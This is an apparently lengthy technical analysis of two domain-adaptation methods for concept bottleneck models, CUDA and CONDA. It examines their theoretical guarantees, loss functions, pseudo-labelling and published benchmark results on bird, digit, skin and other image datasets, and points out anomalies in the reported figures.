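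The conclusion that 0.7 permits no relaxation also depends on how the code scales the domain loss. The paper's proof averages the loss over the two domains, so chance performance gives a loss of log 2. If the code adds the two losses without halving the sum, chance performance gives 2 log 2 (about 1.386), and a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an averaged loss of 0.35. The four tolerances in the table would then become 0.54, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.34 nats, and every transfer would be heavily relaxed.

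The released code may omit the factor of one half from the domain-adversarial loss. It depends on the tllib library, and the documentation of dalib, which appears to be an earlier version of tllib, writes this loss as a sum of two expectations without that factor. Documentation is often careless about constant factors, so the formula is weak evidence of what the code computes. The release's instructions describe τ only as a relaxation threshold for the "transfer loss", which fits either scale. Printing the loss when D gives every image a probability of 0.5 would show which scale the code uses.

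### When the domain classifier is not optimal

In practice D takes one update per batch and lags behind the encoder. A classifier that isn't optimal has a higher loss than D*, so

L_d ≥ log 2 − JSD(p_S, p_T)

If the measured loss reaches τ, then the divergence is at least log 2 − τ, but the theorem's tolerance was supposed to be an upper bound. A weak domain classifier's loss can reach τ while the embeddings are still far apart, and the encoder then stops aligning them too early. One way to check is to freeze the encoder after training, train a fresh domain classifier until it stops improving, and see whether its loss on held-out images is still at least τ.

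The penalty is also small. On the transfer from skin types I–II to III–IV, λ_d is 0.1 and τ is 0.3, so the last term of L_total cannot exceed 0.03. With λ_c at 10, a fall of 0.003 in the average concept loss would offset the penalty for domains that D can separate perfectly. An encoder with unlimited capacity could avoid this trade-off, because the label and concept losses use only source images and don't constrain how it aligns the target embeddings. A real encoder shares its weights between the domains, so it may well end up outside the tolerance.

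Xu and colleagues describe the trade-off differently, saying that giving up some alignment lowers the concept error in the last term of their bound. But that term measures concept error on source images, and the frequency argument above suggests that forced alignment causes most of its harm on target images, where no concept loss counteracts it. Relaxing alignment could therefore help the target concepts, though the bound doesn't capture this effect.

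### The assumption that labels are equally common

A second theorem covers the full method, assuming that the class labels have the same frequencies in both domains. Under that assumption, the best encoder is supposed to preserve all the information in the image about the label and reach the maximum of the capped domain loss, while the concept network recovers the true probability of each concept given the image.

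The proof needs at least one encoder that both preserves the label information and satisfies D. Its example is E₀(x) = P(y | x), the list of true class probabilities for an image, which is argued to be independent of the domain because the labels are.

That doesn't follow. Suppose half the birds in each domain are waterbirds, and every source photograph is clear, so the class probabilities are always 0 or 1. Half of the target photographs are so blurred that both classes have a probability of 0.5. The label distributions match, but E₀ outputs 0.5 only in the target, so D can use that value to tell the domains apart. The divergence is 0.22 nats, more than a threshold of 0.5 allows. The proof needs the stronger assumption that images are equally informative about the label in both domains, which a low-level shift such as blur is likely to violate.

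Relaxation can also help when label frequencies differ between domains, although the theorem excludes this case. In Wu and colleagues' example, dogs make up half of the animals in one domain and a quarter in the other. Embeddings that distinguish dogs correctly in both domains must differ between them by at least 0.034 nats. Any threshold up to about 0.66 allows this difference, but a threshold of 0.7 on the paper's scale does not.

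### Guarantees that hold only on source images

The second theorem's results about labels and concepts come from losses that use only source images. The concept network recovers P(cᵢ = 1 | x) for images that could have come from the source domain, but it can minimize the concept loss regardless of what it outputs for images that occur only in the target domain.

An encoder could, for example, give target ducks the embeddings of source sparrows, and target sparrows the embeddings of source ducks. The model would then predict the wrong bird's label and concepts for every target image. If ducks and sparrows are equally common in both domains, D still can't do better than chance. The source losses can also be as low as possible, and all the theorem's conditions can hold on the images that the losses cover.

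Such a large mix-up is unlikely when the bird is clearly visible, because the pretrained backbone already represents ducks similarly in the two domains, and the encoder would have to undo that similarity. Partial mix-ups between similar species are more plausible. D would not detect them, because it compares only the overall distributions of embeddings in the two domains, not whether matching embeddings belong to the same kind of bird.

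### Predicted embeddings, ideal embeddings and the probabilities people read

CUDA's domain classifier takes predicted embeddings from both domains as input, whereas the bound uses ideal source embeddings. The true source concepts are available in training, so CUDA could follow the bound literally, but this would probably make the method worse. Every ideal source embedding consists of pure "present" and "absent" vectors, while target embeddings are mixtures such as 0.8 of one and 0.2 of the other. The classifier could therefore identify the target domain from the mixtures alone. The easiest way for the encoder to counter this would be to push the target probabilities towards 0 and 1, which would make the model more confident without making it more accurate. Using predictions for both domains avoids this problem but loosens the connection to the theory.

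The choice of D's input affects the explanation more directly, because a person who uses the model reads the concept probabilities ĉ, while D receives only the mixed embeddings v. According to the first theorem, the divergence between the domains' concept probabilities can't exceed the divergence between their embeddings. That would be true if each embedding determined the probabilities behind it, but the mixing formula doesn't ensure this, as noted above.

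An invented concept with one-number vectors shows how the two can come apart:

| | v⁺ | v⁻ | ĉ | Mixed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Target image | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The domain classifier and the label predictor receive 0.8 in both cases. The embeddings are perfectly aligned and the label is the same, but the explanation marks the concept as "present" for one image and "absent" for the other. If the concept is present in both, adaptation has corrected the label, but the "absent" explanation is still wrong.

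Feeding ĉ to the domain classifier together with v would make the theorem's claim true, because the joint input would contain the probabilities. But this wouldn't show that the probabilities were correct for any particular image.

### Relaxing in one direction

Xu and colleagues credit the idea of relaxed alignment to work from 2022 and 2023 on adapting between many domains arranged in a graph or taxonomy. Wu and colleagues' 2019 relaxation for two domains differs because its limit of 1 + β applies only to representations that are more common in the target than in the source.

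Suppose half of the source birds are waterbirds and the target contains only landbirds. Landbird representations are then twice as common in the target as in the source, which β = 1 permits. If the domains are swapped, waterbird representations occur in the target but never in the source, so the ratio of target to source frequency is infinite and no β permits it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 nats in both cases, so CUDA treats them alike, penalising both at a threshold of 0.5 and neither at 0.3.

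The asymmetric rule makes more sense for the label. The label predictor learns only from source embeddings, so its output for an embedding unlike any of them is a guess. Source embeddings that no target image uses do no harm. With a threshold of 0.5, CUDA's symmetric rule applies no penalty even when as many as 46% of target images have embeddings that never occur in the source.

The asymmetric rule can be too strict for the explanation to stay accurate. Suppose the concept list includes webbed feet and water, and webbed feet never appear without water in the source. A duck in a forest then has a combination of concepts that no source image has. Wu and colleagues' condition would force its representation to match one that occurs in the source, so if the concepts can be read from the representation, at least one of them must be wrong. CUDA can leave some such ducks unaligned, but only while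 they are a minority of the target images. If every bird in the target domain has a new combination, the correct embeddings don't overlap with the source at all, the divergence is log 2, and any threshold above zero pushes the model towards a false description.

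## What adversarial alignment achieved in tests

Xu and colleagues tested CUDA on nine transfers. It had higher label accuracy, concept accuracy and concept F1 than every other concept-based model they trained, but the gains in labels and concepts differed greatly in size. On Waterbirds-2, its label accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than a plain CBM's, while its concept F1 was only one point higher.

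### The nine transfers

Three of the transfers use bird photographs, in the three versions of Waterbirds described earlier, with bird-part concepts from CUB.

Three more tests use digits. GPT-4 proposed a list of shapes for these, and the researchers screened it by hand, keeping 11 as concepts: ring, line, arc, corner, semicircles, triangle, wedge, line at the top, line at the bottom, curve at the top, and curve at the bottom.

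The last three use photographs of skin conditions, with one range of skin tones as the source and another as the target. The concepts come from SkinCON, a dataset with 48 concepts chosen by two dermatologists. Its images come from online atlases and from a smaller, cleaner collection, which Xu and colleagues left out because of its size.

The table compares a plain CBM, trained only on source images, with CUDA. All figures are percentages measured on the target domain.

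| Transfer | Concept accuracy, CBM → CUDA | Concept F1, CBM → CUDA | Label accuracy, CBM → CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2 | 93.6 → 94.6 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 74.8 → 92.9 |
| Waterbirds-200 | 93.5 → 95.2 | 83.1 → 85.1 | 63.9 → 75.9 |
| Waterbirds-CUB | 93.4 → 94.6 | 82.1 → 82.8 | 63.9 → 74.7 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 86.3 → 98.5 | 72.9 → 97.2 | 49.7 → 95.2 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 89.6 → 95.2 | 79.5 → 91.0 | 65.0 → 82.5 |
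| MNIST to USPS | 90.7 → 98.8 | 79.3 → 97.5 | 61.8 → 96.0 |
| Skin I–II to III–IV | 94.1 → 95.4 | 52.2 → 79.9 | 72.4 → 78.9 |
| Skin III–IV to V–VI | 92.3 → 94.6 | 56.2 → 79.6 | 78.8 → 80.6 |
| Skin III–IV to I–II | 94.2 → 95.5 | 54.3 → 80.2 | 70.5 → 76.5 |

### Birds: better labels from nearly the same concepts

The closest comparison to CUDA without its domain classifier is a concept embedding model trained without random corrections. On Waterbirds-2, that model mislabelled 31% of the birds in the target domain, while CUDA mislabelled 7%. Their concept accuracy was nearly the same, at 94.2% for the embedding model and 94.6% for CUDA. If the list has the usual 112 concepts, CUDA got about half a concept more right per photograph.

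That is unlikely to explain the extra correct labels, unless the corrections fell on the few concepts that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Some concept scores may also have moved in the right direction without crossing the cut-off, which would help the label predictor but leave concept accuracy unchanged.

A third possibility is that adaptation mainly removed background information from the rest of the embedding, so that the label predictor had to rely more on the bird.

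If this is right, adaptation left the concepts about as accurate as before but improved the explanation in one respect, by making the label depend more on the named concepts and less on other information. None of the three measures in the table can show this. One could test it by rounding CUDA's concept predictions to 0 or 1 and passing them to a label predictor trained on true source concepts. An accuracy near 93% would mean that the named concepts are enough to produce the labels.

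The pattern is similar on the two 200-species versions. On Waterbirds-CUB, label accuracy rose by 10.8 points and concept F1 by 0.7.

### Digits: concepts and labels that rise together

When the domain shifted from MNIST to MNIST-M, which adds coloured backgrounds to the digits, CUDA nearly doubled label accuracy and raised concept F1 by 24 points. The digit concepts make it hard to separate improvement in concept prediction from improvement in label prediction, although the results seem to show a full recovery in both.

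Xu and colleagues seem to have assigned the shapes to digits rather than to individual images, since they reject automatically generated concepts for lacking explicit relationships with the classes. If so, the concepts are class-level, like CUB's. Every 0 then counts as containing a ring, even if the writer left it open, and a network can get all 11 concepts right by recognising the digit and outputting the concepts assigned to it.

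The error rates are consistent with such a network. The number of wrong concepts divided by the number of misread digits is between 2.7 and 3.4 for both the plain CBM and CUDA on all three digit transfers. A model that gave the list for the wrong digit would produce a steady ratio like this, because the lists for two digits typically differ by a few shapes. A model that detected shapes separately could produce the same ratio by chance, so this isn't proof. Still, the digit results are only weak evidence that CUDA repaired the detection of shapes.

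### Skin: a large concept gain over a weak baseline

In Xu and colleagues' published figures for the skin transfers, concept F1 rises by 23 to 28 points over the plain CBM and label accuracy by only 2 to 6, the opposite of the bird pattern. These transfers are also the best test of the explanation, because SkinCON's concept labels describe individual images.

The size of the gain depends on how the researchers calculated F1, which they call only "the related concept F1 score". They probably did not pool all "present" predictions into a single score. If they had, the plain CBM's figures on the first skin transfer would imply that at most 9.1% of the concepts are present, but CUDA's figures on the same images would imply that at least 9.2% are. The bird results would also require at least 15% of the concepts to be present, whereas about 10% are present in the list that Koh and colleagues made.

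The numbers fit much better if the F1 is an average of two scores, one for present concepts and one for absent ones. Under this common convention, a model that always predicts "absent" scores about 48%, the average of zero on present concepts and about 0.97 on absent ones. The plain CBM's 52% would then mean that it detected almost none of the skin concepts. Its F1 on present concepts would be about 0.07, compared with about 0.62 for CUDA.

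On the same reading, the plain CBM found about eight of the roughly 11 concepts present in each Waterbirds-CUB photograph, rather than the 17 that pooling implies.

The plain CBM's label accuracy on skin is also odd because it has zero spread across repeated runs on all three transfers, although concept accuracy varied by up to 0.6 points. Separately trained models rarely make exactly the same number of mistakes unless they all give every image the same label. This would also fit the concept scores, since a label predictor that receives "absent" for nearly every concept would tend to produce the same output. Comparing the label accuracies (72.37%, 78.82% and 70.49%) with the share of the most common diagnosis in each target set would show whether this happened.

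If the plain CBM predicted the same class for every input, CUDA beats that constant prediction by 1.8 to 6.5 points. The concept embedding model's 76.3% on the darkest skin tones would be worse than the constant prediction.

It is also unclear what problem CUDA fixed. A model that misses nearly every concept in the target domain may have missed them in the source domain too, because most skin concepts are rare and predicting "absent" is usually correct. Xu and colleagues report only target results, so the effect of the shift can't be separated from poor training. CUDA gives the concept loss a weight of 10 on these images. Training a plain CBM with the same weight, and measuring its concept F1 on source images first, would show how much of the gain comes from alignment.

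### Adding concepts to an ordinary adaptation model

Xu and colleagues also report bird results for the simple combination described earlier, an ordinary adaptation model with an added concept layer. In percent, they are:

| Transfer | Concept F1, simple combination | Concept F1, plain CBM | Label accuracy, simple combination | Label accuracy, plain CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2 | 71.9 | 83.9 | 66.8 | 74.8 |
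| Waterbirds-200 | 74.0 | 83.1 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Waterbirds-CUB | 73.6 | 82.1 | 60.7 | 63.9 |

The aligned model's concept predictions are 9 to 12 points worse than those of a CBM with no adaptation. Alignment can therefore accompany a clear loss in concept quality, even when label performance is almost unchanged, as on Waterbirds-200.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard adaptation design doesn't suit concept learning. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't identify which difference makes CUDA work better than the simple combination. CUDA has a bottleneck, represents each concept with a vector, feeds those vectors to its domain classifier, and relaxes the alignment. A single linear layer may also be too weak to predict 112 concepts well.

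### What relaxation contributed

The evidence on relaxation specifically is a set of density plots for two concepts. The plots compare the concepts' true distributions in the source and target domains with those predicted with and without relaxation. Xu and colleagues report that relaxed alignment leaves larger differences between the domains, which brings the predictions closer to the true distributions and therefore gives "higher final classification accuracy".

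The density plots cover concepts 54 and 97, which Xu and colleagues selected. Only the bird list is long enough to include a concept 97, so these are two of about 112 bird concepts. The plots compare distributions rather than individual images. If 17% of the target birds are brown and the model predicts brown for 17% of them, the distributions match even if the model has picked the wrong birds. The plots also don't show the accuracy of the unrelaxed model, which is needed to support a claim about label accuracy.

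The main results suggest that relaxation matters less than alignment. On the scale used in the paper, five of the nine transfers have a threshold too high to permit any relaxation, yet CUDA still improved label accuracy on those five by up to 17 points. Among the skin transfers, the one with the widest tolerance reached a concept F1 of 79.9%, while the two with none reached 79.6% and 80.2%. This comparison is rough because the transfers differ, and training each one with and without the cap would be a better test.

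The plots are also hard to reconcile with the published thresholds unless they come from Waterbirds-2. The other two bird versions are among the five transfers without relaxation, so training on them should give nearly the same result with or without the cap. If the plots come from one of those two, the code probably calculates the domain loss on the larger scale discussed earlier.

### Correcting concepts after adaptation

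On the three bird transfers, Xu and colleagues replaced growing shares of the predicted concepts with their true values. They report that CUDA "significantly outperforms the baselines across all intervention ratios" in both concept and label accuracy.

The concept half of this result adds nothing to the table above. If a model gets a share e of its concepts wrong and a person corrects a randomly chosen share r of all concepts, the expected concept accuracy is

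1 − (1 − r) e

On Waterbirds-2, the concept error rate e is 6.4% for the plain CBM and 5.4% for CUDA. Correcting half the concepts would therefore raise concept accuracy to about 96.8% for the plain CBM and 97.3% for CUDA. Correcting all of them would bring both models to 100%, leaving CUDA with no advantage in concept accuracy.

The label curves are more informative because they depend on how the label predictor responds. CUDA starts 8 to 18 points ahead of the better baseline, so a lead at every ratio could reflect only that head start. It is more useful to compare how much each model gains from the same corrections. Even a large gain would be evidence about the label predictor rather than about the concepts CUDA predicts without corrections, as MixCEM's results without a concept loss showed.

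The experiment could also reveal leakage poisoning when all concepts are corrected, because CUDA still computes its "present" and "absent" vectors from the image. If alignment has made those vectors similar in both domains, CUDA should then be as accurate on target photographs as on source photographs. Checking this also requires an intervention curve for the source domain.

### Baselines that predicted a single class

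Xu and colleagues also compared CUDA with post-hoc CBMs and with CONDA, Choi and colleagues' method for updating post-hoc CBMs on unlabelled test data. In the digit tests, CONDA scored only 9.75% on MNIST-M, 9.80% on MNIST and 17.89% on USPS, with zero spread across runs.

The USPS test set has 2,007 images, of which 359 (17.89%) are zeros, according to Stanford University's description of the data. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, according to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, and 980 of them (9.80%) are zeros. CONDA almost certainly answered "zero" for every image. It also got the same scores, to three decimal places, with three different concept sets, as it would if its answer no longer depended on the concepts.

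Other baselines collapsed in the same way. A post-hoc CBM with automatically generated concepts scored 11.35% on MNIST, again with zero spread. That is exactly the share of ones in the test set (1,135 of 10,000 images). CLIP, without any training on the task, scored 13.15% on USPS, which is also the share of ones there (264 of 2,007 images).

CONDA takes its pseudo-labels partly from CLIP's zero-shot predictions, so on digits it was trained on labels that were mostly wrong. The same was true for bird species on Waterbirds-200, where CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 1.9% and CONDA's final accuracy was 0.8%. CONDA seems to have worked only on Waterbirds-2, where it reached 70.2%.

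Xu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that CONDA is less robust than an ordinary post-hoc CBM, and that compressing concepts works poorly for domain adaptation. The scores support only the narrower conclusion that CONDA fails when its pseudo-labels are nearly useless. The scores are weak evidence of how CONDA compares with CUDA on a task that CLIP can partly solve.

The skin results for these baselines contain another anomaly. For the transfers from III–IV to V–VI and from III–IV to I–II, all three methods have identical scores, including the spread:

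| Method | III–IV to V–VI | III–IV to I–II |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 72.50 ± 0.00 | 72.50 ± 0.00 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.64 ± 0.14 | 72.64 ± 0.14 |
| CONDA | 14.58 ± 0.00 | 14.58 ± 0.00 |

CLIP and other methods in CUDA's comparison have the same scores on two transfers, although one target set contains the darkest skin tones and the other the lightest. CLIP's score here doesn't depend on a source domain, so it should change with the test images. Either the researchers tested these methods on the same images twice, or they copied one column into the other. At least one column of the comparison is probably wrong, and the published averages include the repeated values. The error doesn't affect CUDA's own figures, which differ between the two transfers.

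### Adaptation methods without concepts

The other five baselines are adaptation methods that predict only labels. CUDA has the highest average label accuracy in each group of three transfers, at 81.2% on birds (the best competing average is 68.3%), 91.3% on digits (77.3%) and 78.7% on skin (77.1%).

The lead on birds comes entirely from Waterbirds-2, where the five methods scored between 43.5% and 56.0%, about as well as guessing between two classes. One of them, GH++, which balances the training signals for classification and alignment, scored 45.7%. Yet when GH++ was trained on species labels instead, it identified the exact species in 79.9% of the same target photographs, and a bird's species determines whether it is a waterbird.

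The difficulty therefore does not come from the photographs. The scores fit the earlier argument that a method with only two labels can keep features of the background and discard those of the bird, while CUDA's bird-part labels discourage this. Those labels are the same for a whole species, so they give the model nearly as much information as species labels would, and the result on Waterbirds-2 shows the value of this extra annotation as much as the value of CUDA's design. When the competing methods also had species labels, GH++ beat CUDA by 4.0 points on Waterbirds-200 and 4.8 on Waterbirds-CUB.

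The digit baselines may be weaker than they should be. The domain-adversarial network scored 37.6% on MNIST to MNIST-M, below the 49.7% of a plain CBM with no adaptation. Ganin and Lempitsky had reported more than 75% for their method on the same transfer a decade earlier. Differences in the network or training settings could explain the gap, but a well-tuned version would probably reduce CUDA's lead. The results are closer on the skin data, where the best competing method comes within 0.3 points of CUDA on the darkest skin tones, less than the spread of CUDA's own runs.

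### The limits that Xu and colleagues name

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that CUDA performs worse than GH++ on Waterbirds-200, but they don't mention the larger gap on Waterbirds-CUB. They suggest that balancing classification against alignment matters more when there are many classes, and propose adding a balancing mechanism like GH++'s to CUDA. They also expect a more advanced adaptation backbone to improve the results.

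The paper's other stated limit, which matters more for the explanation, is that the tested shifts mainly involve backgrounds and other factors unrelated to the label. For bird-part concepts, a new background is only a low-level shift. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how CUDA behaves when concepts begin to indicate a different label, or when they become much more or less common, which is the kind of difference that relaxed alignment is meant to allow.

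No independent group appears to have replicated these results yet, so the figures for CUDA and its competitors all come from the same group. A replication on skin images would be especially useful if it reported concept F1 separately for present concepts, in both the source and target domains.

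## Adapting a deployed model with unlabelled test data

CUDA needs the source images during adaptation, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. Choi and colleagues designed CONDA for that situation. It updates a post-hoc CBM on one batch of unlabelled test images at a time and leaves the pretrained network φ unchanged. For each batch, it first adjusts the concept directions C to address concept scores that change under noise. It then adjusts the label predictor (W and b) to address reliance on the wrong concepts, and finally a few added concepts to address gaps in the concept list.

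### Where the pseudo-labels come from

All three steps learn from pseudo-labels. CONDA gets them from two classifiers that use the same features φ(x) as the CBM but bypass its concepts. One is a zero-shot classifier, which compares an image's features with those of a short text for each class, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, and picks the closest class. The other is a linear probe, a single layer trained on φ(x) with source labels. CONDA uses the prediction of whichever classifier is more confident as the pseudo-label.

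Choi and colleagues expect a shift to have already made the CBM's own predictions less accurate, so they don't use them, although that would be simpler. Their method assumes that the pretrained network has seen more varied images than the CBM's training set contains. The linear probe benefits less from that variety. If every waterbird in the probe's training data was on water, the probe can be confidently wrong about a duck in a forest, and the confidence rule would then select its answer.

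Whoever trained the model must save the linear probe as well as the mean and covariance matrix of each class's concept scores. With 200 concepts and 100 classes, for example, the covariance matrices contain 4 million numbers.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes methods that prepare for adaptation during source training from methods that work on any existing model but rely on unreliable training signals. CONDA has the drawbacks of both to some degree, since it needs saved statistics and depends on pseudo-labels.

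### Moving the concept directions

The first step, concept-score alignment, tries to give the label predictor the kind of scores it received in the source domain. For an image with concept scores v = Cφ(x), CONDA measures the distance to each class y as

D_y = (v − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (v − μ_y)

where μ_y and Σ_y are the saved mean and covariance. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as small if the concept's score normally varies a lot within the class. Given the pseudo-label ŷ, the loss is

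L_align = average of log(D_ŷ / D_other) + λ_frob ‖C − C_source‖²

D_other is the mean distance to all the other classes. The last term penalises moving the concept directions away from their original positions.

Take a single concept, "fur", with an average score of 0 for birds and 4 for cats and a variance of 1 in both classes. A noisy photograph of a bird scores 1.5. Its squared distance is 2.25 from the birds and 6.25 from the cats, and the loss without the penalty term depends on the pseudo-label:

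| Pseudo-label | Loss | Effect of training on the score |
|---|---|---|
| bird (right) | log(2.25 / 6.25) ≈ −1.02 | lowers it towards 0 |
| cat (wrong) | log(6.25 / 2.25) ≈ +1.02 | raises it towards 4 |

The slope of the loss is 2.13 whether the pseudo-label is right or wrong, so a wrong pseudo-label affects the update as strongly as a right one. All images share the same concept directions, so the updates from two similar birds with opposite pseudo-labels would roughly cancel out.

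The stated aim is to match the source distribution of scores within each class, but the loss keeps falling as an image approaches its class mean, and it has no lower limit. In this example, a cat that scores 5 is ordinary because it is one standard deviation from the mean, yet moving its score towards 4 still lowers the loss. Alignment would therefore change the concept directions even if no shift had occurred, and only the penalty term limits the change.

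Correct pseudo-labels can also harm the explanation. Waterbirds in the source data have high "water" scores because they appear on water. When a waterbird appears in a forest, alignment pushes its "water" score up to match. The concept direction can do this only by responding to something else, perhaps the bird's shape. The predicted label may then be right, but the image gets a high "water" score without containing water. The loss doesn't compare scores with what the image contains, so it doesn't promote faithfulness in the sense proposed by *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

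A label predictor can lose accuracy even when its inputs stay familiar. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted MixCEM's concept representations in two dimensions and found that they appeared to stay within their usual distribution on shifted images, even before anyone corrected the model's concepts. Without corrections, MixCEM's label accuracy still fell sharply on noisy bird photographs.

### Retraining the label predictor

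The second step holds the concept directions fixed and trains W and b to predict the pseudo-labels:

L_label = average of −log p(ŷ | x) + λ_sparse L_sparse(W)

Here p(ŷ | x) is the probability that the whole adapted model assigns to the pseudo-label. L_sparse is an elastic-net penalty, a weighted sum of the weights' absolute values and their squares. The absolute values get 99% of the emphasis, so the penalty pushes many weights to zero.

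If a label predictor treats water as evidence for waterbirds but the target domain shows them on land, this step can fix it either by giving more weight to the bird or by making land count as evidence for waterbirds. The loss is equally low for both rules if both reproduce the pseudo-labels.

### Adding residual concepts

If the list has no useful bird concepts, no choice of W can use them. The third step therefore adds r new concept directions C′ with their own weights W′ and b′, so that the adapted model becomes

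f(x) = W C φ(x) + b + W′ C′ φ(x) + b′

The new parameters start at random values. CONDA trains them together while the original concepts and their weights stay fixed, using the loss

L_residual = average of −log p(ŷ | x) + λ_sim L_sim − λ_coh L_coh

L_sim, which is meant to prevent redundant concepts, is the average cosine similarity between new and old directions plus the average similarity among the new ones. But cosine similarity is lowest, at −1, for opposite directions, and the opposite of "water" measures the same thing with the sign reversed. Penalising the squared cosine would avoid this.

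L_coh is the average projection of the k images in the batch that score highest on each new concept. CONDA sets k to the batch size divided by twice the number of classes, which gives 8 on Waterbirds, where the batch size is 32. The term should make each concept represent a recognisable group of images, but a direction that all the images share would also score well.

CONDA runs each step for 20 rounds of training per batch on most datasets, and 50 on MetaShift, before predicting that batch's labels. A batch takes about 0.2 seconds on Waterbirds and 17 seconds on CIFAR-100, where producing the pseudo-labels takes nearly all of that time.

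### Gains and losses

Choi and colleagues tested CONDA with concepts from three sources. The first was a general-purpose concept bank. They also used directions that an algorithm learned by maximising accuracy, which have no guaranteed meaning, and a list of concept names generated by GPT-3. The table gives accuracy on the target domain, in percent and averaged over classes, before and after adaptation:

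| Target | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Concept bank | Learned concepts | GPT-3 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
| MetaShift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
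| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, which the model classifies as benign or cancerous. CONDA had little to correct on this dataset because the unadapted concept-bank model was slightly more accurate at the new hospital (89.7%) than at the original ones (89.1%).

The largest gain is nearly 29 points, on Waterbirds, but the adapted concept-bank model was still right only 43.0% of the time on the class it handled worse, which is poor for a task with two classes. On MetaShift, where the task is to distinguish cats from dogs, the adapted models are accurate enough to be useful.

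CONDA reduced the accuracy of the learned-concept model on three of the five datasets. Choi and colleagues explain in their limitations appendix that on those datasets the model was already more accurate than both pseudo-labelling classifiers, so it was learning from pseudo-labels that were worse than its own predictions. A developer without target labels can't check for this. Comparing accuracy on source data isn't a reliable test either, because the GPT-3 model beat both classifiers on all five source datasets and still improved with adaptation on every target.

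Choi and colleagues also ran their corruption tests at a mild severity, 2 rather than the usual 5, because the strongest corruptions made the pretrained network too inaccurate to supply pseudo-labels. The modest gains on CIFAR therefore apply to shifts chosen partly because the pseudo-labels stay accurate enough to use.

### How far the model copies its pseudo-labels

On Waterbirds, the three models scored between 32.0% and 46.2% before adaptation and between 60.7% and 62.7% after it, close to the zero-shot classifier's 61.1%. On MetaShift, their scores were up to 6.8 points apart before adaptation and within 0.2 points of each other after it, just below the zero-shot classifier's 94.7%. On corrupted CIFAR-10, their scores after adaptation were within 0.8 points of each other and close to the linear probe's. This is the pattern to expect if adaptation mostly replaces each model's answers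 with the pseudo-labels.

The added concepts make it easy for the adapted model to copy the zero-shot classifier or the linear probe. On a two-class task, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two class scores, which in all three models is a weighted sum of the features. Training can set a new concept's direction freely, so a single added concept can supply any such sum. The adapted model could therefore reproduce either classifier exactly, whatever the named concepts contribute.

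Choi and colleagues also replaced the pseudo-labels with the true target labels, and separately with refined pseudo-labels. The refinement slightly alters each image, for example by cropping it, and takes a vote among similar images. The results for the concept-bank model, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Source accuracy | Target, standard pseudo-labels | Target, refined pseudo-labels | Target, true labels |
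|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 84.4 | 90.1 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 61.3 | 97.3 |
| Waterbirds | 97.8 | 60.7 | 62.8 | 95.4 |
| MetaShift | 97.9 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 |

They describe the last column as an upper bound that better pseudo-labelling could approach. But the CIFAR-100 model was only 66.0% accurate on clean images after ordinary training, so it can hardly have learned to recognise 97.3% of corrupted ones. More likely, it memorised the labels of each batch during adaptation and repeated them when tested on the same images. The column therefore probably shows how well CONDA reproduces the labels it receives.

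On Waterbirds, it reproduced about 95% of the true labels. If it reproduced pseudo-labels equally well, whether or not they were correct, an accuracy of 60.7% would mean that about 62% of the pseudo-labels were correct. This estimate is rough because labels that fit the images are probably easier to learn, but it is close to the zero-shot accuracy.

Copying doesn't explain every result. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the learned-concept model stayed at 70.8% although neither pseudo-labelling classifier exceeded 56%. When Choi and colleagues used a pretrained network designed for chest x-rays on Camelyon17, the classifiers scored 48.9% and 68.4%, but the model fell only from 88.7% to 86.0%.

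The most direct test would be to count how often the adapted model agrees with a wrong pseudo-label. Another would be to adapt the model on one batch and test it on the next before updating it again, which would separate what it has learned about the new domain from what it has memorised.

### When the pseudo-labels are worse than the model

The limitations appendix includes a failed case that makes copying easier to see. Choi and colleagues added the strongest level of Gaussian noise to MetaShift photographs, which reduced the zero-shot classifier's accuracy to 70.5% and the linear probe's to 83.5%. The concept-bank model was more robust than either. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

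| Adaptation | Average over classes | Worse class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| Concept directions only | 62.0 | 27.9 |
| Label predictor only | 71.3 | 47.6 |
| Both | 67.6 | 39.8 |

Retraining the label predictor lowered the model's performance almost exactly to that of the zero-shot classifier. Moving the concept directions hurt performance even more, as the "fur" example would suggest when wrong labels are frequent.

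The unadapted model scored higher on these noisy photographs than on MetaShift's ordinary target photographs, where it scored 84.5%. Heavy noise shouldn't improve the score, so the noisy photographs probably kept the familiar backgrounds from the source domain.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the robustness of the pretrained network limits CONDA, and suggest using better pseudo-labelling or a more robust network. CONDA collapsed on digits in Xu and colleagues' tests, which is an extreme example of the same weakness.

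### Which step helps with which shift

Choi and colleagues also ran the three steps separately. On corrupted images, adjusting the concept directions helped most and did better alone than the full method. The same was true on Camelyon17, where the hospitals' images differ mainly in appearance. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, that step had little effect, but retraining the label predictor and adding concepts helped. Retraining alone matched or exceeded the full method on these two datasets.

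The paper's text attributes these results to the learned-concept model, but the figure caption attributes them to the concept-bank model. The caption is more likely to be right, because the text describes improvements on corrupted CIFAR images, where CONDA made the learned-concept model worse.

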